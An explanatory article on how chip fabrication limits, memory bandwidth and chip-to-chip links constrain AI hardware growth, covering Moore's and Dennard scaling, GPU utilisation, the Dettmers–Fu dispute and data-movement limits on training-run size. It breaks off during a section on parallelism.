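# Limits of chip fabrication and chip-to-chip bandwidth on the growth of AI hardware

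## How chips are built, linked and measured

AI hardware consists of the processors that do a neural network's arithmetic, the memory that feeds them, and the links that let thousands of processors work on one job. Computing hardware has improved roughly exponentially for about sixty years, and many forecasts of AI progress rely on this continuing. But transistors, the switches inside a chip, have become harder to shrink, and data has become harder to move, both between memory and processor and between processors. Some analysts conclude that the gains are nearly over. Others expect them to continue by other means, and some expect a ceiling on the largest single training run even if hardware in general keeps improving. Judging between these views requires knowing how a chip works, where its data travels, and which of several quantities people mean by "hardware growth".

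### Transistors, lithography and nodes

A transistor is a switch that a voltage turns on and off. Current flows between two terminals, the source and the drain, through a short strip of silicon, the channel. A third terminal, the gate, sits above the channel, separated from it by a thin insulator. When the gate's voltage rises past a threshold, the channel conducts. Below the threshold, the switch is off, though a little current always leaks through. A handful of transistors make a circuit that combines two bits, and enough of those circuits make a unit that multiplies two numbers. An AI processor holds tens of billions of transistors or more.

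Manufacturers print a chip's components together, using a technique called lithography. As Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* describes it, a machine shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, where the light reacts with a photosensitive coating. Chemicals then etch the pattern into the wafer, and repeating these steps many times builds up the layers of a circuit. Features much smaller than about half the light's wavelength blur, so manufacturers have spent enormous sums to move to shorter wavelengths. The machine exposes one rectangle of the wafer at a time, and the largest rectangle it can print, called the reticle limit, caps the size of a single chip.

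Engineers call each generation of chip manufacturing a node. A node's name once gave a length measurable on the chip, but it no longer does. For example, transistors on N2, a node from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, don't need to have any part two nanometres long. Asterisk describes transistors that "use 3 nm", which refers to the name of a node. Elsewhere it gives the actual size of ordinary transistors' features, which is tens of nanometres.

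### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, considered how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, but beyond some point flaws ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises. Moore put the number that minimized cost at about 50 components per chip at the time and observed that it had been doubling roughly every year. He saw no reason for that rate to change much for ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975.

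Moore based his forecast on a line through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975 he slowed the predicted rate to a doubling every two years, the version most people now quote.

Moore's law is an observation about how many transistors fit on a chip at the lowest cost per transistor. No physical principle requires it. Transistor density kept rising after cost per transistor stopped falling, which Asterisk, citing an industry consultancy, dates to 2011. The observation doesn't cover speed, but *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law* (Shalf, 2020) uses the name more loosely, for a doubling of performance and functionality about every two years at fixed cost, power and area. Buyers got roughly that for several decades because a second trend held at the same time.

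The second trend concerns heat. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens to a transistor if a designer divides all its dimensions and voltages by a factor κ and multiplies the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by κ. The electric field inside the device stays the same, while current, capacitance and the time a circuit takes to switch each fall by a factor of κ. Power is voltage times current, so it falls by a factor of κ². Area also falls by a factor of κ², so power per unit of area stays constant.

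At κ = 1.4, roughly the shrink from one node to the next in the classic period, the same area holds twice as many transistors, each one switches 1.4 times as fast, and the chip runs no hotter. Dennard and colleagues built devices at κ = 5 to check their rules, and the measured currents agreed well with the prediction.

They also found that shrinking a transistor does not change how steeply its current falls as the gate voltage drops below the threshold. The fall is exponential, and its steepness depends on temperature. Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* says the original paper ignored leakage, which is unfair. They left leakage out of their power calculation, but they identified the problem, considered cooling the chip to get around it, and saw that cooling would upset their other scaling rules.

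In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained why voltages had stopped falling. To lower the supply voltage without slowing the transistor, a designer must also lower the threshold voltage, and leakage rises exponentially as the threshold drops. In one of their examples, changing the threshold by about 160 millivolts changes leakage a hundredfold. The thresholds they calculated for fast 90-nanometre circuits were already down to about 180 millivolts. At the rate in that example, halving them would have multiplied leakage about thirteen times. From the 130-nanometre node on, supply voltage fell slowly if at all.

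The industry had never followed the rules strictly. Horowitz and colleagues report that supply voltage stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, and that power density rose thirtyfold over the two decades they examined, largely because designers raised clock speeds faster than the transistors alone would have allowed. Designers had room to increase power density at first, but they had used it up by the mid-2000s.

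If transistors again shrink by a factor of κ = 1.4 but the voltage stays the same, the energy of each switching event falls only by a factor of 1.4, while the number of transistors in the same area doubles. At an unchanged clock speed, the chip gives off 1.4 times as much heat per unit of area. If the clock speed also rises by a factor of 1.4, as the old rules allowed, the heat doubles. Clock speeds therefore stalled at around 3 gigahertz for desktop processors, and designers used the extra transistors to add more units working in parallel. Horowitz and colleagues explain that two units at half speed can do the work of one at full speed for less energy, provided the job can be divided. The National Research Council (2011), an American advisory body, listed the move to multiple cores and the breakdown of Dennard scaling together among its findings.

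Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have run for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would have melted. That is reasonable as history, but the two are still separate claims. Transistor counts kept rising after Dennard scaling ended and power density stopped holding constant, but buyers lost the increase in speed that used to come automatically with each node. A claim that "Moore's law" has ended may therefore mean that transistor counts have stopped rising, that cost per transistor has stopped falling, or that Dennard scaling is over. The evidence for each is different, and only the end of Dennard scaling dates back some twenty years.

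Wires gain much less from shrinking than transistors do. A thinner wire has more resistance, which cancels the benefit of its lower capacitance, so a signal takes as long to cross the shrunken wire as it took to cross the original. In their 1974 paper, Dennard and colleagues expected this to make faster transistors hard to exploit wherever signals had to travel far, as they do in AI hardware.

### The path of a number through a system

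The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, is an example of a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip with thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) traces the route that data takes through such a chip. A weight, which is one of the numbers that a neural network learns in training, follows this route.

The weight starts in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. This memory can transfer 3.35 terabytes per second, a rate called its bandwidth. Latency is the delay between requesting the weight and receiving it. It is a fraction of a microsecond, regardless of how many other bytes are transferred at the same time.

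The weight moves from HBM into the L2 cache, a store on the processor itself. It then passes through the shared memory of one of the chip's many small processing blocks and a register before reaching a tensor core, the circuit that does the multiplying. Each store is smaller and faster than the one before. The chip copies a whole tile of the matrix inward at once and reuses it many times before fetching another. While the tensor core works on one tile, the next is already on its way. This overlap hides most of the latency, because the order of the tiles is known in advance, but the tensor core still has to wait if there is too little bandwidth to deliver tiles as fast as it uses them.

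The tensor core multiplies the weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. This multiply-accumulate, or MAC, counts as two floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done each second. In a large model, the running total may still be incomplete because several chips have each worked on a slice of the same matrix. They must add their partial totals together and all receive the result, an exchange called an all-reduce. Each chip has to receive nearly two numbers over the network for every number in the result.

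If the other chips are in the same scale-up domain, the partial total crosses a link such as Nvidia's NVLink. A scale-up domain is a group of chips connected so closely by the fastest available links that it can work almost as one machine. In a standard H100 system, eight GPUs share a domain, and newer systems join more. Beyond the domain, data travels over the scale-out network, often InfiniBand, which connects the domains into a cluster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the bandwidths below, which combine traffic in both directions. The last column divides the H100's peak of about 10^15 MAC per second by each bandwidth.

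| Where the data moves | Bandwidth per GPU | MAC the chip can do per byte moved |
|---|---|---|
| HBM to processor | 3,350 GB/s | about 300 |
| NVLink, within a group of 8 GPUs | 900 GB/s | about 1,100 |
| NVLink, across 32 such groups | 450 GB/s | about 2,200 |
| InfiniBand, beyond that | 100 GB/s | about 10,000 |

Bandwidth falls with each step away from the chip. To keep its tensor cores busy, a chip must do over thirty times as much arithmetic on each byte that crosses the cluster as on each byte from its own memory.

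Latency grows too. A single InfiniBand message takes about a microsecond, and an all-reduce among eight GPUs over NVLink takes about ten, since it involves several exchanges. This delay matters more for small messages. At 50 gigabytes per second in one direction, a gigabyte takes 20 milliseconds to transfer, so an extra microsecond is negligible. A kilobyte takes 20 nanoseconds, so a one-microsecond delay accounts for nearly all of the total time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that an operator who lacks bandwidth can buy more of it, though this leaves some processors idle, but once latency is the limit, adding chips doesn't increase speed any further.

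### Arithmetic intensity and the H100

A task's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte moved. If this is lower than a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth, the task leaves the chip partly idle.

At 8-bit precision, where each number occupies one byte, the H100 can do about 2×10^15 FLOP/s, or 10^15 MAC per second. Dividing the MAC rate by the chip's memory bandwidth of 3.35×10^12 bytes per second gives about 299 MAC per byte.

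Nearly all the arithmetic in a large language model is matrix multiplication. To multiply a matrix with M rows and K columns by one with K rows and N columns takes M×K×N MAC. Even with perfect reuse inside the chip, it must read both inputs once and write the output once, which comes to MK + KN + MN bytes. The chip is in balance when

1/M + 1/K + 1/N = 1/299.

If all three sides are equal, each must be three times 299, or about 900. A multiplication with sides of 300 would provide only 100 MAC per byte, limiting the H100 to at most a third of its peak speed. Changing the precision does not reduce the required size. At 16 bits, the chip calculates half as fast and each number takes up twice the space, so the sides must still be about 900.

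In practice, reading data from memory and doing the arithmetic often take very different amounts of time. Suppose a model has a weight matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 8-bit numbers, or 100 million bytes. Reading it from HBM takes about 30 microseconds. To produce one word for one user, the chip multiplies the whole matrix by a single column of inputs, which takes a tenth of a microsecond. The tensor cores are then idle more than 99% of the time. If the chip serves about 320 users together, it does 320 times as much arithmetic each time it reads the weights, which brings arithmetic and memory into balance. Operators therefore group requests into batches. Faster tensor cores don't help a single user when memory bandwidth is the limit.

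Training uses much larger matrices, but splits them into smaller blocks across many chips. A multiplication with sides of 10,000 splits among 1,000 chips into blocks with sides of 1,000, just above the H100's threshold. With 8,000 chips, the sides shrink to 500, which limits each chip to about 56% of its peak. All of these figures are best cases that assume ideal reuse of data and the speed on the specification sheet. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that chips often run below that speed to avoid overheating.

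### Four meanings of hardware growth

A claim that hardware is improving by some percentage a year can refer to at least four things:

- speed per chip, in FLOP/s at a stated precision;
- speed per dollar, or price-performance;
- speed per watt;
- total installed compute, the combined speed of all the chips in service.

Different people need different measures of speed. An engineer who wants to run a long calculation on few processors cares about speed per chip. A buyer with a fixed budget cares about speed per dollar, and one with a fixed electricity supply cares about speed per watt. A forecaster who wants to know how much AI the world can train and run needs the total. None of these measures has a single true value. For example, Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) warn in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* that figures for performance per watt vary with the precision, the batch size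 and how much of the surrounding system is included.

The four can move in different directions at once. A hypothetical company buys a new generation of chip every two years and keeps the old ones running. All the figures are invented.

| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 1×10^15 | 3×10^15 | 6×10^15 |
| Price per chip | $20,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Power per chip | 1,000 W | 2,000 W | 3,000 W |
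| Speed per dollar (FLOP/s) | 50 billion | 60 billion | 60 billion |
| Speed per watt (FLOP/s) | 1.0 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| Chips bought | 100,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total installed (FLOP/s) | 1×10^20 | 7×10^20 | 6.7×10^21 |

Chips improve more slowly in the second two years than in the first, while total installed compute grows faster. Speed per chip triples in the first period and doubles in the second. Speed per dollar rises by a fifth and then stops rising. Speed per watt keeps rising, but more slowly. Total installed compute grows sevenfold and then more than ninefold.

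The company closes the gap by raising its spending from $2 billion to $10 billion and then to $100 billion, and by year 4 its chips draw 3.5 gigawatts. If its budget had stayed at $10 billion, the last purchase would have added no more compute than the one before it. Total compute can therefore keep growing despite a slowdown in the chips for as long as spending keeps rising, and the first sign of the slowdown is higher spending.

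Speed per chip is the hardest of the four to interpret. The year-4 chip in the table could be two year-2 chips in one package, at twice the price and using somewhat less power than two separate chips. Advanced packaging makes such a product realistic without smaller transistors, because it joins several pieces of silicon with much denser wiring than a circuit board allows. Dropping from 16 bits to 8 can also double the quoted speed, but only models that tolerate the lower precision benefit.

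The figure for installed compute also assumes that every chip runs at peak speed. Asterisk calculates the compute used in a training run by multiplying training time, number of chips, peak speed per chip and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed achieved. It puts utilisation in practice at 30 to 75% at best, and lower as more processors share the job. Whether the hypothetical company can reach such rates with its million new chips depends on how it uses them. Serving a million separate customers would put little traffic on the links between domains, but a single training run across all the chips would load every link.

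## The dispute over whether GPUs have stopped improving

In December 2025 two researchers who specialise in running neural networks efficiently published opposing views on how much more performance GPUs can provide. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued that GPUs have almost stopped improving and that AI progress will soon slow as a result. Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, replied within about a week that the industry uses only a small part of the speed of the GPUs it already has.

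### Dettmers's case

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) starts from the point that computation is physical. A processor must move data from distant places to its arithmetic units and then combine it there. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed to combine data, but the resources needed to move it depend on distance and, he says, rise with the square of the distance. His example is a processor's L1, L2 and L3 caches, which use the same kind of memory, yet the larger ones are slower because a request has further to travel.

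Delay that grows with the square of a wire's length is a worst case. A plain wire twice as long has twice the resistance and twice the capacitance, so a signal takes about four times as long to cross it. Designers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes delay grow roughly linearly with length but uses power and chip area.

Dettmers says that a manufacturer could easily put 10 exaFLOP/s (10^19 FLOP/s) on one chip, but that this speed would be useless because memory couldn't supply the data. Under the balance condition for the H100, a chip this fast with the H100's memory bandwidth would need about 1.5 million MAC for every byte it read. Multiplying square matrices would keep it busy only if they measured about 4.5 million on each side, compared with about 900 for the H100. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024), a study of very large clusters, also places the main technical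 obstacle outside arithmetic, in scaling training across many GPUs once builders have dealt with basic infrastructure.

Dettmers argues that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018 and that every gain since has come from a feature designers could add only once. He lists 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, HBM, hardware that fetches blocks of data from memory while the chip calculates, then 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. After 4 bits he sees only trade-offs, in which a new number format saves memory but reduces speed, or the reverse.

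Dettmers has some authority on that last point because he is known for his work on quantization, which means storing a network's numbers in fewer bits. He writes in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) that Nvidia's Blackwell generation of GPUs implements his findings on which number formats work best.

Dettmers still expects some gains from the way operators arrange GPUs in racks and data centres. The main task there is moving key-value caches, the intermediate results that a language model stores for each conversation. But he thinks these gains will run out in "maybe 2026, maybe 2027". He also accepts that HBM may get faster and that packaging may lower costs, but he does not consider either a major advance.

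Dettmers bases his forecast for AI on how models improve with scale. Each equal step in quality takes a constant multiple of the compute used for the previous one. While GPUs became exponentially cheaper per operation, the cost of each step stayed roughly level. If GPUs stop getting cheaper, the cost rises by the same multiple as the compute. For example, if each step takes ten times the compute of the last and one step costs $100 million, the next three would cost $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. Dettmers concludes that one or perhaps two years of scaling remain before further improvement becomes physically infeasible.

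"Physically" is too strong, because the size of a company's budget is what stops the steps in this example. How long companies can keep raising their budgets is a separate question from how good the chips are.

### Fu's reply

Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarizes Fu's answer. He accepts that the constraints are real but denies that the industry is near them. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often reach only about 20% of the hardware's peak speed, and inference, the running of finished models for users, often stays below 10%. He thinks better joint design of software and hardware, for example to train with 4-bit numbers, could recover much of the rest. He adds that released models were trained on older chips, so they don't yet show the effect of clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest GPUs.

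Dettmers and Fu contradict each other less than the titles of their pieces suggest. The speed a user gets is peak speed multiplied by utilisation. Dettmers writes mostly about peak speed per dollar, and Fu about utilisation. Even if chips stopped improving, useful speed could keep rising for years as engineers learned to use them better.

Utilisation can't exceed 100%, though, so a training run at 20% of peak can gain at most a factor of five from improving it. If useful speed doubled every two years from this alone, the industry would use up that factor in under five years. Fu's headroom is therefore another one-time gain, much like the features on Dettmers's list.

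Together AI promises that joint design will bring the next tenfold gain. Better utilisation alone can't provide that for training, because going from 20% to 100% is only a fivefold gain. 4-bit arithmetic would also have to double peak speed, and no real training run comes close to 100% utilisation.

Fu's claim about the lag is better supported. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) of the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that by August 2025 nobody had carried out a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs in one scale-up domain. The software was still immature, and the copper links inside the rack were unreliable even after long testing. The leading models in use in December 2025 were therefore probably trained on older chips, so any disappointment with them was weak evidence about Blackwell.

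But the lag doesn't show that newer chips are a better buy. Patel and Nishball calculated that a GPU in the new rack costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, so it must train more than 1.6 times as fast to give a buyer more training per dollar.

### What the utilisation measurements show

Low utilisation leaves room for improvement only if engineers can raise it. A chip may sit idle because nobody has written good kernels (small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU) for it. It may also sit idle because data can't reach it any faster, in which case low utilisation is evidence for Dettmers's position.

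The clearest measurements come from Patel and Nishball, who compared successive versions of Nvidia's software by training a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on the same 128 H100s. At 16 bits, utilisation rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December, so the same GPUs did nearly 60% more work. At 8 bits, it rose from 29.5% to 39.5%.

Some of this gain came from better arithmetic kernels, and some from rewritten communication routines that occupied fewer of the chip's processing blocks, leaving more of them free to calculate. Part of the overhead of moving data was therefore due to software. The figures are favourable because Nvidia ran its own scripts on its own cluster, but the cluster was equally favourable at the start of the year, so it does not explain the gain.

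The same measurements also support Dettmers. At the December rates, 8-bit training did only about 1.46 times as much useful work as 16-bit training, despite twice the peak speed. Some parts of the job, including communication, speed up less or not at all with faster arithmetic, so they take up a larger share of the time. Utilisation fell here because peak speed rose, not because the programmers made a mistake.

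In a second test, Patel and Nishball measured the effect of adding GPUs with the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3 70B. They kept the amount of work per group of GPUs constant and increased the number of groups, going from 64 GPUs to 2,048. At 16 bits, utilisation fell only slightly, from 54.5% to 53.7%. At 8 bits, it fell from 38.1% to 35.5%, most likely because faster arithmetic leaves less time to move the extra data between GPUs while they are computing.

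Data movement also affects how engineers divide a model. The benchmark split each layer of the GPT-3-sized model across four GPUs, although an H100 server has eight. The model's internal width is 12,288, so each of the four GPUs does 3,072 multiply-accumulate operations towards a partial total before exchanging it with the others. With eight GPUs, each would do only 1,536, which means less arithmetic for every number exchanged.

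Meta reached 41% utilisation at 16-bit precision when it trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,000 H100s. Utilisation fell slightly, to 38%, in a later stage that used much longer texts, which Patel and Nishball attribute to the extra communication. Even at this scale, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every piece of text, got about twice the utilisation that Fu quotes.

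Both of Fu's examples are mixture-of-experts models, which explains part of the gap. Such a model sends each piece of text to only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. This saves much arithmetic, but the data has to travel to the chips that hold those experts. According to BestHub's *Why DeepSeek‑V4’s MFU Drops*, a technical write-up of uncertain authority, DeepSeek rejected training methods that would have saved more memory because they would have competed with this traffic for the InfiniBand links.

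A design with low utilisation can still be the better one. Patel and Nishball estimate that the main training run cost $29.1 million for Llama 3 405B and about $5 million for a DeepSeek model. Making every expert process every piece of text would raise DeepSeek's utilisation, but most of the extra computation would be wasted. The gap between 20% and 54% is therefore a poor estimate of what better software could recover.

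Software gains also shrink as a chip matures. For a small Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, Patel and Nishball found only a slight improvement between November 2024 and April 2025. By then, the H100 generation had been in mass use for nearly two years. With a new chip, software performance starts low and the gains begin again.

Companies with enormous numbers of GPUs can do far worse than these benchmarks. The Information reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was getting about 11% of full-speed output from roughly 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to a person who had seen the figure in an internal memo. That would equal the output of 55,000 GPUs at full speed. The figure doesn't show how much of the loss came from poor software, slow links or badly organised work. But Meta got nearly four times that rate from a single large job, which suggests that much of the waste is particular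 to xAI.

### Low utilisation in inference

Much of the apparent waste in Fu's single-digit figures for inference follows from how language models produce text. If an H100 needs about 320 simultaneous users to stay busy, as in the earlier example, an operator serving 3 to 30 at a time gets 1% to 9% of peak, however good the kernels are. Larger batches help until users find the replies too slow or their key-value caches fill the memory. All users share the weights, but each conversation has its own key-value cache, so the GPU has to read more caches as it serves more people.

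Software can still greatly improve a new chip's performance. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes work to run DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, on AMD's MI355X GPU. In 26 days, engineers raised throughput per GPU by a factor of 110.5, from about 20 tokens (pieces of words) a second. That figure is misleading by itself because the first version barely worked. Most of the gain came from getting a new model to run properly on a less well-supported chip.

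Part of that gain came from 4-bit weights. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores its experts in 4 bits and uses 8 bits for its attention layers, which relate one part of a text to another. On the day of release, AMD's chip could run only a version stored entirely in 8 bits. So a feature that Dettmers counts as already used up was still producing gains in 2026, though AMD's customers saw none of them until the software supported it.

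This doesn't yet confirm Fu's point about training. A model can store its weights in 4 bits even if the training arithmetic wasn't done in 4 bits. Training in 4 bits is harder because it depends on adding up many small corrections. For inference, 4-bit storage alone helps a great deal, because halving the bytes per weight halves the time spent reading them.

Dylan Patel has since made a much larger claim for joint design, arguing in Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x* that a doubling in the model, another in the kernels and others in the chip can multiply to a hundredfold gain. A gain that size takes between six and seven independent doublings, and his own example shows why independence is hard to get. DeepSeek shaped its experts to suit Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the resulting model runs poorly on Google's TPU chips. Part of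 a gain made this way is lost when the hardware changes.

Dettmers agrees that inference software has room to improve, at least outside the largest companies. He says efficient serving now requires many GPUs and many users, so that communication can overlap with calculation. With better software, he thinks, a small operator could run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic run theirs. When both men appeared on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026) in January, Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels. If he is right, companies may recover the wasted speed sooner, but the agents would not increase the amount they can recover.

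### Does a list of one-off gains predict an end?

Dettmers lists the features accurately, but the list's implications depend on why each feature can't be repeated, and the reasons differ.

| Feature | What it improves | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers | Arithmetic and data movement | At most two more halvings, to 2 bits and 1 bit |
| Tensor cores | Arithmetic | Larger units, if memory can feed them |
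| HBM | Data movement | Faster and larger generations of the same memory |
| Fetching data during calculation | Waiting time | Little, once the chip hides most of the waiting |

The argument is strongest for precision, because 4 bits can be halved only twice, and each halving leaves fewer distinct values for representing a weight. It is weakest for HBM, because Dettmers himself expects HBM to improve. Chipmakers can keep making the stacks faster after the one-time switch to stacked memory.

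The dates don't fit well either. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 already had HBM and fast 16-bit arithmetic, and its V100 of 2017 had tensor cores, so half of the features that supposedly improved GPUs after the 2018 peak were on sale before it. Dettmers may have had cheaper consumer cards in mind, which received tensor cores later, but he doesn't say so. The list of features can't show whether performance per dollar peaked in 2018, because that requires price data.

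The same list written in 2018 would have had only the first three items. It would have seemed just as reasonable then to conclude that designers had run out of improvements, but 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic were still to come. Six unrepeatable improvements in about a decade are, if anything, mild evidence that there will be a seventh. To predict that there won't be, Dettmers needs a separate reason to think designers have run out of options. He has one for number formats, but for everything else he relies on a general rule that linear progress takes exponentially growing resources.

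That rule may well be true, but it was presumably just as true during the decades when chips improved fastest. Manufacturers overcame it by spending exponentially more. The rule implies that each improvement will cost more than the one before, but it can't be used to predict when improvements will stop.

A reader commenting on Dettmers's essay objected that it also leaves out analog hardware, such as memristors, which store a weight as an electrical resistance and multiply by it in place. This would reduce data movement because the weights would stay in their cells. The reader said analog hardware promises to be orders of magnitude more efficient, but cited no measurement. A promising laboratory device is a long way from a chip that can train a large model, so the objection weakens Dettmers's certainty more than his forecast for the next few years.

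### From hardware to AGI

Dettmers argues that nobody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that can do everything a human can, including physical work. Even if everything he says about GPUs is true, his argument needs at least three more premises to reach that conclusion.

Dettmers argues that better algorithms can't take the place of better chips, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is close to physically optimal and new ideas in a mature field mostly refine old ones. On robots, he argues that data from the physical world is too expensive to collect, and that the remaining unsolved tasks, such as stitching sleeves onto shirts, aren't worth much money. He also argues that a highly capable AI couldn't speed up its own improvement, because it would face the same rising costs as human researchers.

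None of these follows from the physics of moving data, and Dettmers's own examples count against the first. He says that the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai reach frontier performance without great resources, and he prefers a Moonshot model to one of Anthropic's for programming. If he is right, these companies did not catch up through better hardware.

His work on coding agents shows the same thing on a smaller scale. He started with an 8-billion-parameter model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The model often misspelled the names of functions it tried to look up. Adding a search that found the nearest real name raised its score to 7%. Making sure its commands always ended properly raised it to 14%, and further changes of this sort to 24%. OpenAI's much better-known GPT-4o scored 25% at the time. None of these changes needed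 a faster chip. They show that AI needn't stop improving as soon as hardware does, though not that such fixes can continue forever.

Conversely, GPUs could improve for decades without producing AGI if AGI requires something besides more compute. Evidence about chips helps estimate how much computation people will be able to afford, but predicting AGI from that estimate also requires a theory of intelligence.

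### His earlier forecast

Dettmers has predicted a hardware wall before, in a comment on the forum LessWrong from around 2020. He wrote that chips would reach five limits "within a couple of years": the size of atoms, the heat a surface can shed, errors in printing very small structures, the speed of light and the poor scaling of on-chip memory. He considered two more orders of magnitude of capability realistic and anything beyond that wishful thinking. He also expected mixtures of experts to add one or two orders of magnitude, but did not make clear whether these came on top of the other two.

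He didn't define "capability", so the forecast is hard to score. Training compute is the easiest interpretation to check. A standard estimate is six operations per parameter per training token. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3×10^23 FLOP. Llama 3 405B followed in 2024 with 15 trillion tokens, or about 3.6×10^25 FLOP. That is about 115 times as much, so one openly documented model had exceeded the two orders of magnitude within four years. Unofficial estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, are around 3×10^26 FLOP, about a thousand times the figure for GPT-3.

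Much of this increase came from using more chips, so it doesn't refute his claim about the limits of a single chip, but it does count against his claim about clusters. He wrote that "networking scales abysmally" and that doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubled training time. Meta's 41% on 16,000 GPUs is about three-quarters of the rate in the SemiAnalysis test of the same model on 2,304. The comparison isn't exact, since one was a real training run and the other a benchmark, but it implies a far smaller loss than he described.

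He was right that mixtures of experts would matter, but he also expected the industry to switch within years to wafer-scale chips, which use a whole silicon wafer as one processor. Leading developers didn't switch for their largest training runs. In August 2025 Patel and Nishball could name only Nvidia's H100 and H200 and Google's TPUs as chips anyone was using to complete such runs.

Dettmers's prediction that models "will not improve much further" has turned out to be his least accurate. In January 2026, he himself advised that AI agents should write more than 90% of all code and text.

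As of October 2026, it is too early to judge the dates in his December 2025 essay. He expected one or two more years of scaling, which would end between December 2026 and December 2027, and rack-level improvements until 2026 or 2027. The earlier forecast did poorly, which is a reason to give these dates less weight. But it failed largely because companies bought vastly more chips, and they can't multiply their spending by the same factor many more times, so its failure doesn't refute the new dates.

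The early end of Dettmers's range for racks looks doubtful. Nesov, a forecaster who writes on LessWrong, expected a gigawatt of Google's Ironwood TPUs to come into service during 2026. The smallest of these scale-up domains joins 256 chips with a total of 50 terabytes of memory, and larger ones draw on groups of 9,216 chips. That was a forecast about deployment, and a larger domain isn't automatically cheaper. But it means that the 72 GPUs in Nvidia's rack are well short of any physical limit on how many chips can work closely together. The later date is harder to judge, because Dettmers never says how large a gain would still count as meaningful. If racks in 2028 do 20% more work per dollar than racks in 2027, Dettmers could still say that progress had ended, while Fu could say it was continuing.

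## The argument that data movement limits the size of a training run

Dettmers's forecast concerns how much computing a dollar buys. Even if chips kept getting cheaper, adding more of them to a training run might eventually stop helping. In November 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated the scale at which this would happen with H100-generation hardware. They concluded that in a three-month training run, GPUs are used less efficiently beyond about 2×10^28 FLOP, and that a run of about 2×10^31 FLOP is impossible regardless of budget.

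Both limits apply to a single run in which all the chips work on one model in lockstep, and neither caps the world's total computing. They come from theory, because a direct test would take millions of GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled only the large matrix multiplications of a transformer and made generous assumptions about the rest, such as that GPUs never break down. If their other assumptions hold, real runs should do somewhat worse.

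### Four ways to split the work

Training repeats the same step many times. The GPUs run a batch of text through the model, then work backwards through it to find the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in each weight that would reduce the error. They then adjust the weights. GPUs can share a step in four ways.

Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs its own copy of the model and its own part of the batch. The groups work separately until the end of the step, when they must add up their gradients so that every copy makes the same change. This requires each copy to receive nearly two numbers for every weight. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the paper for general readers, gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers used 64 copies. With 180 billion weights, each copy received about 350 billion numbers per step.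 That amount does not depend on batch size, so with larger batches, data parallelism moves less data per token.

Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices within a layer across GPUs, so the GPUs must combine their results with an all-reduce after every one or two matrix multiplications, for every token. It produces the most traffic of the four methods. When developers split a matrix by both rows and columns, using four times as many GPUs halves the data each GPU receives but cuts its arithmetic to a quarter, so each GPU does half as much arithmetic per byte received.

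Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. Each stage passes one list of numbers per token to the next, which is little traffic, but the last stage has nothing to do until the first tokens reach it. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages. With p stages and m microbatches, the simplest schedule leaves each GPU idle for this share of the time:

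(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

An eight-stage pipeline is idle 47% of the time with eight microbatches and 11% of the time with 56. A better schedule removes all the idle time if there are about twice as many microbatches as stages. But splitting a batch into more microbatches makes each one smaller, so a GPU does less arithmetic each time it reads its weights from memory.

Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. It places the experts on different GPUs and sends each token to the GPU that holds its expert. The traffic is light if each token goes to only one expert, and a single transfer can move a token to both its next layer and its next expert.

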